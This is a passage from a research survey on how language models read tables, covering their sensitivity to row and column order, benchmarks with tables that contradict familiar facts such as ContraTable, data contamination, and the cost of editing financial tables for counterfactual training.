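| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.7% | 9.1% | 11.0% | 80.5 | 80.0 | 79.4 |

Most of GPT-6 Luna's changes would have occurred without any reordering. Its accuracy also fell to 75.6 when it received the original tables a second time, so its lower scores on shuffled tables are not evidence of an order effect. Repetition explains almost none of the changes for the other two models. Order does affect these models, but the changes nearly cancel out, so their accuracy stays almost the same.

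Accuracy fell so little here partly because TabFact has only two verdicts, so a wrong verdict that changes normally becomes right. In open question answering, a wrong answer that changes usually becomes another wrong answer, so the same amount of instability lowers accuracy more. GPT-6 Luna also ran without its reasoning mode, so these results do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 handle reordered tables in open questions.

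### Why column order may matter more

In Dong and colleagues' results, changing the columns generally did more harm than changing the rows. They suggest that this follows from writing tables out row by row. Here are the first three lines of the financial table from the opening section, in their original order, with the last two rows swapped, and with the columns reversed:

`In dollars | 2019 | 2018 || Total revenue | 34,298 | 37,566 || Total costs | 4,550 | 6,240`

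`In dollars | 2019 | 2018 || Total costs | 4,550 | 6,240 || Total revenue | 34,298 | 37,566`

`2018 | 2019 | In dollars || 37,566 | 34,298 | Total revenue || 6,240 | 4,550 | Total costs`

Swapping the rows leaves the text of each row intact, but reversing the columns changes every row and moves the labels to the end. "Total revenue" now comes directly before 6,240, the cost figure for 2018. A model that relies on labels coming before their numbers could easily mistake 6,240 for revenue. Reversing only the year columns and leaving the labels on the left would show how much of the loss comes from moving the labels.

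Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*. They generated tables of 256 random values and asked three small language models to find a row by its value in one column and return its value in another. They wrote out each table both row by row, with the headings at the start, and column by column, with each heading beside its values.

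Writing the table row by row worked better for tall tables, and writing it column by column worked better for wide ones. With 64 rows and 4 columns, the row format scored 42 to 54 percentage points higher, depending on the model. With 4 rows and 64 columns, the column format scored 35 to 59 points higher.

When one model, Qwen Coder, answered incorrectly on the wide tables written by row, it chose a cell in the correct row 69% of the time but in the correct column only 4% of the time. On the tall tables written by column, its wrong answers were in the correct column 77% of the time and in the correct row 7% of the time. The usual row format keeps each row's cells together in the text, so columns are harder to identify because the model has to match positions across the sequence. The column format creates the same difficulty for rows.

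*Towards Platonic Representation for Table Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result. GPT-3.5's numerical representations of tables were less stable after a complete reordering of the columns (a stability score of 0.42) than after a complete reordering of the rows (0.77).

However, reordering columns does not always do more harm than reordering rows. On WikiTableQuestions, Bhandari and colleagues found that swapping rows lowered the larger models' exact match from 36% to 30%, while swapping columns lowered it only to 35%. On TAT-QA, the two changes did almost equal harm (30% and 31%, from 33%). Zhang and colleagues also found little difference between reordering rows and reordering columns. The format makes models sensitive to column order, but the loss in accuracy depends on the table's width, the question and the model.

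### Attention to the right cells

Language models process text with attention, a set of weights that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Two studies looked for signs of the order effect in these weights.

Bhandari and colleagues measured attention entropy, which is low when the attention weight falls on a few tokens and high when it is spread out. For example, over four cells, equal weights of 0.25 have an entropy of 2 bits, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have about 0.24 bits. In Llama3-8B-Instruct on WikiTableQuestions, the kinds of reordering that changed entropy more also reduced accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (p = 0.037). The relationship was strongest in the middle layers. However, each data point in the correlation is a kind of reordering, and the p-value suggests there were only five. The result also comes from one model and does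 not establish that the change in attention caused the errors.

For the attendance question, Dong and colleagues found that after the reordering, attention from the answer to the cell naming the State of Origin series fell from 0.0149 to 0.0032, and to its attendance figure from 0.0082 to 0.0025. They interpret this as a failure to retrieve the right evidence. However, the second answer copied out much of the table, and tokens that copy other rows give those rows more weight, so the lower attention may be a result of the changed answer rather than its cause.

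The other measurement avoids this problem because it concerns only the table. Attention from the start of each row to the end of the previous row rose from 0.0174 to 0.0261, while attention within rows fell from 0.0093 to 0.0086. The reordering had moved average attendance to the last column, so each attendance figure came directly before the name of the next competition. The model may have connected these figures with the wrong competition, as in the revenue example above, but this is a hypothesis based on a single table.

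### Order sensitivity and position shortcuts

A model is order-sensitive if reordering a table's rows or columns changes its answers. One possible cause is a learned position shortcut, such as favouring the leftmost year column. A model with this shortcut should do better when the column containing the answer moves into that position and worse when it moves out, and its wrong answers should come from whichever year column is leftmost.

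Dong and colleagues report average scores, which do not reveal this pattern. A preference for the leftmost year could explain the losses from reversing the columns in TAT-QA, but so could difficulty with labels at the end of the row. Their search exploits either weakness because it only looks for an order that makes the right answer less likely. The results are therefore evidence that the models are sensitive to order, but they do not establish whether a position shortcut is the cause.

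Ma and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on the cause, and it suggests that the errors come from a limit in how models read tables as text. The tables contained random values, so the models could not rely on familiar facts or frequent answers. When the format changed, the errors moved from columns to rows, even though the tables and questions stayed the same. A fixed preference for one column would not produce this reversal. However, the models had only around 3 billion parameters, and larger ones may match positions more reliably.

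Two other findings fit this explanation. *RoTA* (2026) reports that reordering the text lowered a system's accuracy from 65.37 to 57.27, even though the system also received a separate, unchanged representation of the table. Order effects also occur outside tables. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy differed by 40 points between the best and worst arrangements of a batch of separate items.

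Learned habits can still contribute to a model's sensitivity to row and column order. Most tables put labels on the left and related rows together, so training on them does little to teach a model to read other layouts. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that further training does not automatically remove this sensitivity. They tested Qwen3.8-27B and two decision models trained from it, Clef and Kev-27B. Renaming the answer options changed 25.5% of Qwen's classifications of table rows, but only 5.5% of Clef's and 4.9% of Kev-27B's. Shuffling the columns still changed about 15% of the two decision models' classifications, compared with 20% of Qwen's. Dong and colleagues propose training models on the most harmful orders, but they did not test this.

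Accuracy can also depend on a cell's position when the table has not been reordered. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *WildTableBench*, gave models 50 spreadsheet images and asked for the value at a given address, such as B7, in 2,489 lookups. Accuracy was generally highest near the top left and lower for rows further down and columns further right. Several models did slightly better again at the bottom edge, perhaps because the border makes a row easier to locate. Even the strongest models were less accurate at the bottom right.

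This pattern resembles the lower accuracy for answers near the bottom in FREB-TQA, but it does not prove that the models learned to prefer the top left, because cells far from the row and column labels are harder to locate and different positions held different values. Huang and colleagues scaled each model's heatmap between its own lowest and highest accuracy, so a model that ranged from 97% to 99% would show the same contrast as one that ranged from 10% to 90%. The heatmaps therefore show where each model does worse, but not how much worse.

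## Tables that contradict familiar facts: the ContraTable benchmark

A model that answers from remembered facts is right as long as the table matches those facts, but it may be wrong if the table contains recent changes, private data or simulated data.

A table that contradicts familiar facts can test whether a model relies on memory when the table is present, which reordering or deleting the table cannot show. *The Table Says Otherwise* (Wang and Liu, 2026) introduces such a test, ContraTable, which has 214 matched pairs of questions built from a football database and a copy with selected facts changed.

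### Building a consistent copy of the database

The data come from the football website Transfermarkt and cover more than 37,000 players and 400 clubs. They form a relational database, in which shared identifiers link several tables. A join combines linked tables, such as one that gives each player's country of citizenship and another that gives each country's capital.

Wang and Liu changed facts that models are likely to know, such as a country's capital and continent, a club's stadium and country, and a player's citizenship and date of birth. They left records of transfers and matches unchanged.

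A program makes the changes. Within a column, it passes the values around one-to-one, so every new value is a valid one and none stays where it was. With four countries, the result could look like this:

| Country | Real capital | Capital in the altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | Madrid |
| Spain | Madrid | Rome |
| Italy | Rome | Berlin |
| Germany | Berlin | Paris |

The program replaces each value only once. If it changed every "Paris" to "Madrid" and then every "Madrid" to "Rome", France and Spain would both end up with Rome. It updates linked fields together, such as a country's name and its code, and changes numbers and dates only slightly. It leaves identifiers unchanged, so every join still works. Links between cells are usually not declared in financial tables, so consistent edits there take much more work.

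GPT-5.5 drafted the question templates, and Wang and Liu reviewed them. A program then computed the right answers from each database. Wang and Liu sorted the questions into three levels:

| Level | Pairs | What the question requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | Reading one row of one table | What capital city is listed for a given country? |
| 2 | 79 | Following links between tables | What capital city is listed for a given player's citizenship country? |
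| 3 | 74 | Working out which rows matter, then comparing, counting or ordering them by date | On a given date, did a player's club and citizenship countries share a continent? |

The prompt told the models to use only the supplied tables, which contained all the necessary rows and some irrelevant ones. It asked for a short answer and a brief explanation, but not step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o judged the answer and the explanation together, because a model can get a yes-or-no question right for the wrong reason.

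### Results

Each cell gives the percentage of correct responses on the original database, then on the altered copy:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4 → 100.0 | 94.9 → 88.6 | 94.6 → 89.2 | 95.8 → 92.1 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100.0 → 100.0 | 94.9 → 84.8 | 77.0 → 58.1 | 90.2 → 79.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 → 96.7 | 89.9 → 69.6 | 66.2 → 55.4 | 84.1 → 72.4 |
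| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 96.7 → 98.4 | 92.4 → 72.2 | 59.5 → 44.6 | 82.2 → 70.1 |
| Gemma-4-E2B-it | 91.8 → 86.9 | 74.7 → 43.0 | 45.9 → 33.8 | 69.6 → 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5 → 68.9 | 78.5 → 35.4 | 40.5 → 31.1 | 68.2 → 43.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 80.3 → 65.6 | 63.3 → 34.2 | 43.2 → 35.1 | 61.2 → 43.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 73.8 → 57.4 | 30.4 → 16.5 | 29.7 → 28.4 | 42.5 → 32.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 45.9 → 34.4 | 10.1 → 7.6 | 28.4 → 23.0 | 26.6 → 20.6 |
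| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.0 → 1.6 | 0.0 → 1.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 5.1 → 0.9 |

The stronger models could read a single changed cell almost perfectly. GPT-5.4-Mini lost nothing at level 1, but it lost 10.1 points at level 2 (8 of 79 questions) and 18.9 points at level 3 (14 of 74). Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost only 8 of all 214 questions, but this small loss is uncertain because Wang and Liu give no margins of error.

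The last row shows a model without instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. It answered almost nothing correctly even on the original database, so its small drop in accuracy is weak evidence about how much it relies on memory.

### Why joins make memory more costly

Suppose the altered database lists a French player as Italian and contains the capitals shown earlier. A model asked for the capital of the player's citizenship country needs two facts, and it can take each one from the table or from memory:

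| Citizenship | Capital | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Table (Italy) | Table | Berlin (correct) |
| Table (Italy) | Memory | Rome |
| Memory (France) | Table | Madrid |
| Memory (France) | Memory | Paris |

All four routes give the correct answer, Paris, on the original database, so relying on memory does no harm there. Only one route is correct on the altered copy, and each further fact that a question requires adds another chance of error.

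The number of facts alone cannot explain GPT-5.4-Mini's results. If it recalled each fact from memory 5% of the time, it would lose about 10 points on questions with two changed facts. But it would also make about three errors in 61 lookups of changed values, and it made none. Joins seem to make the model more likely to rely on memory, perhaps because the question names only the player and the model must find the country without writing it down. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports similar behaviour on two-step questions outside tables, where models often relied on stored knowledge although the premise contradicted it.

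Wang and Liu conclude that the loss grows as the reasoning gets harder, but only one of the ten models, GPT-5.4-Mini, lost more at each successive level. Six models lost most at level 2. Wang and Liu point out that weaker models' scores have less room to fall at level 3, because these models already answer many of the original questions wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 40.5 on the original level 3 questions, so it could not have repeated its 43-point loss from level 2.

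Low starting scores are only part of the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 55% of its original score at level 2 but only 23% at level 3. The changes may affect some level 3 questions less. For example, two countries can be on different continents both before and after the swap, so a model that relies on memory still correctly answers "no" when asked whether they are on the same continent. Yes-or-no questions are also easier to guess, which may be why Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored higher at level 3 than at level 2 on the original database.

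### How much of the loss comes from memory?

Wang and Liu read the explanations for answers that had changed and found that models often justified these answers with real-world facts, but they do not report how often. They also did not ask the questions without tables to check which facts each model knew, or systematically compare the wrong answers with the real facts. In the example above, an answer of "Paris" would suggest that the model had used memory for both facts, whereas an unrelated city would suggest an ordinary mistake. Wang and Liu plan to add both checks.

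Some of the loss may therefore reflect general difficulty. The program also filled in the names separately for each database, so the two questions in a pair may be about different players, and one may be harder than the other.

Even if memory causes the whole loss, it could do so in two ways. Suppose a model scores 95 out of 100 on the original tables and 80 on the altered ones. It may find the right value for 95 questions but replace 15 of those values with remembered facts on the altered tables. Or it may find the right value for only 80 questions and answer 15 more from memory on the original tables. On a private table with no familiar facts, the model would score 95 in the first case and 80 in the second. Testing it on a third version of the database, with invented players and countries, would show which case applies.

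Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2027), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, used such controls in a related task, finding and correcting errors in a table. They gave films the wrong director, listing Stanley Kubrick for *Taken* (2008), for example, instead of Pierre Morel. Separate questions established which films each model knew, and the count included only edits that restored the real director. The four commercial models knew all 57 films and restored this many directors:

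| Model | Asked to correct errors | Also told to trust the table over outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 | 12 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 | 23 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 53 | 0 |

The first column is not clear evidence of a shortcut, because restoring the real director is a reasonable way to correct an error. The second column is stronger evidence, because those edits violated the instruction. A failure to find the cell cannot explain them, since the model had to find the cell to change it. When the same films had invented titles, no model inserted the real director.

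The effect depends on the model and the type of fact. GPT-6.1-Sol followed the instruction every time, while the open model Qwen2.5-32B still restored 32 of the 53 directors it had learned. Without the instruction, models restored the real city for at most 4% of the hospitals and 14% of the breweries whose cities they had learned.

### Step-by-step reasoning

The models in ContraTable were small or low-cost versions, and writing out the intermediate steps might have helped them. Kulkarni, Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Symbolic Integration for Robust Temporal Tabular Reasoning*, tested this with two older but larger models, using questions about athletes' careers and medals. The scores are exact match:

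| Model and method | Original facts | Changed facts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 56.57 | 42.35 | 14.22 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 69.90 | 48.50 | 21.40 |
| GPT-4o, SQL query | 71.63 | 68.67 | 2.96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, direct answer | 52.91 | 39.92 | 12.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, step by step | 66.46 | 55.75 | 10.71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, SQL query | 65.29 | 65.13 | 0.16 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped both models on changed facts, but GPT-4o improved more on the original facts, so the gap between its two scores widened. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) reports a similar gap on logic problems in text. With step-by-step prompts, average accuracy was 72% when the premises agreed with familiar facts and 58% when they did not.

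For the SQL queries, the model saw the column names but not the values, and the database computed the answer. The small losses suggest that the questions about changed facts did not require much harder logic. However, the two sets contain different numbers of questions, 578 and 699, so this comparison is less exact than ContraTable's matched pairs. These results also don't show how well the strongest reasoning models of late 2026 would do.

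### Earlier tests on tabular inference

*Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2022) had already tested whether RoBERTa relied on memory. The model had to decide whether a Wikipedia infobox supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. It scored 74.88% on the standard test set, but a version given only the statements still scored 60.48%, so many of the answers could be guessed from the wording of the statements.

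Gupta and colleagues tested three weaknesses:

- **Cues in the wording.** They edited statements so that the right label changed from "supports" to "contradicts" or the reverse. Accuracy fell from 68.94% to 51.48%. Similar edits that kept the label had almost no effect.
- **Choice of evidence.** They deleted the rows needed to judge a statement, which should have changed the label to "leaves it open". The model failed to make this change for 76% of the statements it had marked as supported and 79% of those it had marked as contradicted.
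- **Changed facts.** They edited the tables instead of the statements. Accuracy fell from 71.99% to 44.01% when the right label changed, and to 69.65% when it did not.

The drop to 44.01% could come from remembered facts or from cues in the statement's wording, which still suggested the old label. To separate these causes, Gupta and colleagues looked at cases where the statement-only model was wrong on the original, so the wording did not help. In 11.79% of all pairs, the statement-only model was wrong on the original, while the full model was right on the original table but wrong on the changed one. They attributed these errors to knowledge from pretraining.

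But the reverse happened almost as often. In 11.43% of pairs, the statement-only model was again wrong, but the full model was wrong on the original table and right on the changed one. If the full model relied on remembered facts, the first pattern should be much more common, so the near-equal figures could reflect unstable answers. The evidence that it relies on cues in the statement's wording is much stronger. Where the statement-only model was right, the full model was right only on the original table in 33.12% of pairs and only on the changed table in 6.48%.

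Further training on 100 examples with changed facts raised accuracy on the changed tables with new labels from 44.01% to 50.40%, but lowered it on the standard test set from 74.88% to 69.72%. With 300 examples, the scores were 52.09% and 67.34%.

### How often models already know a table

A model's training data can contain the facts in a table without containing the table itself. If it does contain the table, researchers call this contamination. According to *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026), papers on language models for tabular prediction almost never include a check for it.

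In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) checked eight public datasets for contamination. They hid about a fifth of the values in a row and asked models to choose the right ones from five options. They report contamination in Adult (US census data), Titanic, Iris and Credit. Larger models generally showed stronger signs of it.

On Adult, Llama-70B chose correctly 72% of the time. It scored 57% on artificial rows that combined values drawn separately from each column. Much of its success therefore required only knowing which values are common. When codes replaced the column names and categories, its score fell to 19%.

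The evidence for Credit is weaker. Llama-70B scored 39% on the original rows but 68% on the coded ones, and three of the other five models also did better with codes. The models could probably infer the missing numbers from the rest of the row without having seen the dataset. Silvestri and colleagues did not measure how much contamination raises scores, and all eight datasets are for prediction tasks rather than table question answering.

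Yang and colleagues looked for memorised rows by showing models ten consecutive rows and asking for the next. On a table of hospitals, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly gave 47% of the values that were not already in the columns shown. When they excluded values that a simple rule could predict from the full table, the model got 3 of the remaining 144 right. They found no evidence that the models they tested had memorised the rows of their benchmarks.

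Familiar names still made a large difference. In 190 rows of a film table, the year column held three consecutive years, and the model had to choose one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose correctly in 91% of the rows with the real names but in only 18% with invented names, although the years were the same. A score on a table of well-known films can therefore greatly overstate how well a model does on an unfamiliar one, even if the model never memorised the table.

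## The cost of editing a financial table consistently

Developers can also use counterfactual training, in which they pair an ordinary example with a copy whose table they have altered just enough to change the answer. In the financial table from the opening section, raising the 2019 revenue makes 2019 the more profitable year instead of 2018. The question, headings and column order stay the same, so a rule that relies only on those gives the same answer for both tables and gets at least one wrong. A model that answers both correctly has to use some of the figures that changed.

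### Counterfactual training on text

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) introduced the best-known version of the method in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowd workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive and positive ones as negative, and required them to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes.

This weakens cues such as the word "horror", which is more common in negative reviews. Suppose it appears in 60 negative and 20 positive reviews, and the workers leave it in place. The rewritten versions add 60 positive and 20 negative reviews with the word. It now appears in 80 positive and 80 negative reviews, so it no longer predicts the verdict.

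Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT and a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier that here weighs individual words. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Training reviews | Support vector machine: original reviews | Rewritten reviews | BERT: original reviews | Rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
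| 1,700 original and 1,700 rewritten | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The same pool of workers rewrote the training and test reviews, so some of the gain may come from BERT learning how those workers rewrite. But BERT also improved on reviews from other sources. On Amazon product reviews, it scored 85.1 after training on the mixed set, compared with 80.0 after training on the same number of original reviews.

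Workers spent about five minutes on each rewritten review in pilot tests. The whole study, which also covered natural language inference, cost $10,778.

### Why edited examples do not always help

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on Kaushik and colleagues' 8,300 inference examples, about 1,700 of them originals and the rest edited copies. This model did no better on a more varied test set than RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. One likely reason is that minimal edits repeat most of the original wording. The edited set contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with about 60,200 in the ordinary sets.

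The edits also seem to have strengthened an existing shortcut, the link between words such as "not" and the label "contradiction". One test adds "and false is not true" to each statement, which leaves the correct label unchanged. RoBERTa did worse on this test after training on the full edited set than after training on the 1,700 originals alone. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) found that statements with negation words had the "contradiction" label even more often in the edited data than in the originals.

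Joshi and He also identify a more general weakness. An edit often changes only one of the features that determine the answer. Write the two possible answers as *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, and let *x* be a relevant feature that the edit leaves alone. Over an original and its edited copy, the average of *x* times the answer is

½ · (*x* · *y*) + ½ · (*x* · (−*y*)) = 0

If an edit changes the answer but leaves a relevant feature unchanged, that feature becomes uncorrelated with the answer, just as a shortcut would, so the model learns to ignore both. Joshi and He prove that, for a simple linear model, adding such incomplete edits can be worse than adding no edited examples.

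Their experiments show the same effect. RoBERTa trained on examples in which workers had only inserted words scored 79.3 on other examples with insertions, but 67.8 on examples with replaced words. Training on the same number of ordinary examples gave 74.9 on insertions and 75.2 on replacements. Training on more types of edit, with the same total number of examples, improved accuracy on a different dataset.

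The financial table has the same problem. Before the edit, 2018 has both the larger revenue and the larger profit, and after it, 2019 has both. A model that compares revenues instead of profits therefore answers correctly on both tables. A second edit could distinguish the two rules by changing a year's costs but not its revenue. If the 2018 costs rise from 6,240 to 16,240, that year's profit falls to 21,326, which makes 2019 more profitable even though 2018 still has the larger revenue.

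Edited data may also help stronger models less. In Joshi and He's test on a different dataset, BERT scored 60.2 with edited data and 59.7 with ordinary data, while RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 70.0 with edited data and 73.8 with ordinary data. These models are small by current standards, and the studies concern text, so the results show only what might happen with tables.

Whether edited examples are worthwhile also depends on their price. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, studied this with yes-or-no questions about text passages. Workers changed up to four terms in a question, usually to reverse its answer. If a new question costs 1 unit and an edit costs *r*, a group of one new question and three edits costs 1 + 3*r*. With a budget of 1,500 units:

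| Cost of an edit, relative to a new question | Cost of a group of four | Questions the budget buys |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 2.0 | 3,000 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | about 2,140 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 7.0 | about 860 |

Khashabi and colleagues estimated that an edit cost $0.20 and a new question $0.60, a ratio of about a third. They found edits the better use of money when the ratio was below about 0.6, and roughly as good as new questions when both cost the same. They did not test edits that cost more than new questions, but edits to a financial table easily could, because changing one figure often means recalculating several others.

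### One changed figure and five dependent cells

Li and colleagues illustrate the work with a longer version of their table:

| In dollars | 2019 | 2018 | 2017 | Change 2018–2019 (%) | Change 2017–2018 (%) | Three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 34,298 | 37,566 | 32,553 | −8.7 | 15.4 | 34,805.7 |
| Cost | 4,550 | 6,240 | 5,256 | −27.9 | 18.7 | 5,348.7 |
| Net profit | 29,748 | 31,326 | 27,297 | −5.1 | 14.8 | 29,457 |

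The question is which year had the largest net profit, and the answer is 2018. To change it to 2017, the annotator raises the 2017 revenue by 6,000, to 38,553. If the costs stay the same, five other cells must change:

| Dependent cell | Calculation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net profit, 2017 | 38,553 − 5,256 | 27,297 | 33,297 |
| Average revenue | (34,298 + 37,566 + 38,553) / 3 | 34,805.7 | 36,805.7 |
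| Average net profit | (29,748 + 31,326 + 33,297) / 3 | 29,457 | 31,457 |
| Change in net profit, 2017–2018 | (31,326 − 33,297) / 33,297 | 14.8% | −5.9% |
| Change in revenue, 2017–2018 | (37,566 − 38,553) / 38,553 | 15.4% | −2.6% |

Li and colleagues present their edited table as faithful, but they updated only the first four of these cells and left the change in revenue at 15.4%. That cell indicates that revenue grew from 2017 to 2018, but the revenue figures in the same row show that it fell. The mistake does not affect the question about net profit, but it would affect one about revenue growth, so an annotator who reuses the table for several questions has to check every cell.

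How many other cells must change depends on which figure is edited. Raising the 2018 revenue instead would affect seven other cells: that year's profit, plus the average and both percentage changes in each of the revenue and profit rows. In TAT-QA, any sentence in the accompanying paragraphs that mentions an affected figure would also need rewriting.

An annotator can edit a table in several ways that keep the arithmetic consistent. If revenue rises by 6,000, profit can rise by 6,000, costs can rise by 6,000, or the two can share the increase. Raising profit by the full amount changes the answer to the question but raising only costs doesn't, so the annotator has to decide what stays fixed before calculating anything.

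### How much time a hypothetical question saves

The alternative is to leave the table unchanged and add an assumption to the question, such as "if the revenue in 2017 were $38,553". Li and colleagues compared the effort by having four college students write 144 hypothetical and counterfactual examples for randomly chosen TAT-QA tables. On average, a hypothetical question took 45.6% as much time and 40.6% as many modifications as a counterfactual table.

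Li and colleagues' training method needs two hypothetical questions for each original, one that changes the answer and one that keeps it. They say a pair takes 91.2% of the time and 81.2% of the modifications. Both percentages are exactly twice those for a single question, so they were probably calculated rather than measured. Writing a pair may take less time than that, because the annotator has already read the table when writing the second question and may only need to change the number in the assumption.

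Based on these figures, about 219 single hypothetical questions or 110 pairs could be produced in the time needed for 100 counterfactual tables. The time saving is large for single questions and small for pairs. It would matter less if the model learned less from hypothetical questions than from counterfactual tables, and in a test with 16 examples of each kind, counterfactual tables gave slightly better results.

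The study may understate how long it takes to make a table fully consistent. Li and colleagues do not report whether anyone checked the students' edits, and an edit that misses a cell, like the one in their own illustration, takes less time. They also do not report the times in minutes or how much they varied.

However, the table in the paper's illustration is probably harder to edit than most. It takes six modifications, while the 40.6% figure implies about 2.5 for the average counterfactual table, if writing a hypothetical question counts as one modification.

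Li and colleagues' stress test also suggests that many edits are simple. They made it by putting the new number from a hypothetical question into the table without updating any other cell. Two students examined 70 of the 921 examples. On average, they judged 91% of the tables consistent and found that 97% of the answers followed from the context. Either no other figures in the table depended on most of the edited cells, or the students missed some inconsistencies. Their agreement with each other was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.32.

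### Training on inconsistent tables

Annotators could save time by changing one cell and ignoring the rest. To find out what this does to a model, Li and colleagues made 220 inconsistent tables and added them to TAGOP's ordinary training data. They then compared this version with ordinary TAGOP on the stress test:

| Stress-test questions | EM: ordinary training | EM: with inconsistent tables | F1: ordinary training | F1: with inconsistent tables |
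|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of sums (about 10%) | 32.5 | 24.8 | 38.5 | 31.1 |
| Other questions | 32.2 | 28.9 | 40.2 | 37.3 |

Li and colleagues explain the drop with an example in which only the 2018 cost changes, rising to 16,240. The 2018 profit should then fall to 21,326, as calculated above, making 2019 the more profitable year. If the training answer is 2019 but the table still lists the 2018 profit as 31,326, the model has to give an answer that the profit row contradicts. It may learn to link the change in answer to the cost cell instead of the profits.

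This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate inconsistency as the cause because it did not include a third model trained with 220 consistent tables. The drop could also come from other features of the added examples, such as the kinds of questions or the size of the edits. The closest comparison is the test with 16 counterfactual tables, which raised exact match on the stress test from 32.2 to 34.6, but it used a different training objective and far fewer examples.

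The larger drop, of 7.7 points, is also less certain than it looks because it was measured on only about 92 questions, roughly 10% of the stress test. It amounts to about seven answers, while the smaller drop on the other questions amounts to about 27. Li and colleagues report no margins of error or repeated training runs for this comparison.

### When a program can make the edits

A program can easily make consistent edits when it has access to the links between cells, as in Wang and Liu's football database. Spreadsheet formulas make this just as easy. If Li and colleagues' longer table were a spreadsheet, with the headings in row 1 and the labels in column A, the 2017 profit could be the formula `=D2-D3`. Changing the revenue would then update every cell that depends on it, including the one that Li and colleagues missed.

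TAT-QA tables contain only the printed values. A program could try to recover the formulas by looking for sums, differences and percentages that match, but printed tables are not always exact. In the original table above, the change in cost should be −27.1%, not −27.9%, and the change in profit should be −5.0%, not −5.1%. A program that required exact matches would treat these cells as independent and fail to update them, while one that allowed larger errors would find more coincidental relationships.

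Another approach is to invent new tables and ask people for the answers. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, did this to remove faulty programs from the training data of a system that answers questions by running programs on tables. In one example, the correct answer to where the last first-place finish occurred is Thailand. A program that picks the most recent first place gives this answer. A program that picks the first place with the longest time also gives it, but only by coincidence, much like a shortcut.

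Pasupat and Liang separated correct programs from faulty ones by filling each column of a new table with values drawn at random from the same column of the original. They kept sorted columns sorted and made sure entries mentioned in the question still appeared. In one invented table, the correct program gives China and the faulty one gives Germany, so a person's answer based on that table shows which program to discard.

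They generated 30 tables for each question and chose five on which people would answer it, favouring tables on which the candidate programs disagree. Suppose the programs fall into six groups, and programs in the same group always give the same answer. If all six groups agree on a table, a person's answer eliminates none of them. If the groups split into three pairs that each give a different answer, the person's answer leaves only two groups. This selection narrowed the candidates to one group for 32.7% of questions, compared with 22.6% for five tables chosen at random. These figures assume that people always answer correctly.

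When crowd workers supplied the answers, the method discarded 92.1% of the faulty programs, but it also removed the correct group for 9% of questions and every program for 11.3%. Pasupat and Liang attribute these failures to annotation errors, different readings of the question and inconsistent tables, such as one in which a person died before being born. Filling the columns of a financial table independently would cause far more inconsistencies, because totals and percentages would no longer match the figures they summarise.

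Tables with few calculated cells are easier to alter. *Realistic Data Augmentation Framework for Enhancing Tabular Reasoning* (2022) describes a collection of 10,182 tables made from Wikipedia infoboxes, with five counterfactual tables for each original. The paper reports that the altered tables do not contradict themselves. An infobox lists facts about one person or thing, so it has fewer sums and percentages to keep consistent than a financial report.

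A different solution is to keep the altered table out of the training data. Bussotti, Veltri and colleagues (2023), in *Generation of Training Examples for Tabular Natural Language Inference*, developed Tenet, a system that creates statements for a model to check against a table. SQL queries select cells and a relationship between them, and a language model expresses the result as a sentence. To produce a false statement, Tenet takes these steps:

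1. It copies the table and introduces errors, for example by shuffling the ages and adding or removing a row.
2. It writes a sentence that is true of the altered copy, such as "Mike is younger than Anne".
3. It pairs the sentence with the original table, in which Mike is 47 and Anne is 22, and labels it false.

The altered copy can be inconsistent without harm because the model never trains on it. On the fact-checking dataset Feverous, models trained on up to roughly 1,500 of Tenet's examples were about as accurate as models trained on the same number of human-written ones. Human-written examples were better with larger training sets, and also on two other datasets, TabFact and InfoTabs. *Accelerating tabular inference* (Veltri, Santoro and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent demonstration of Tenet.

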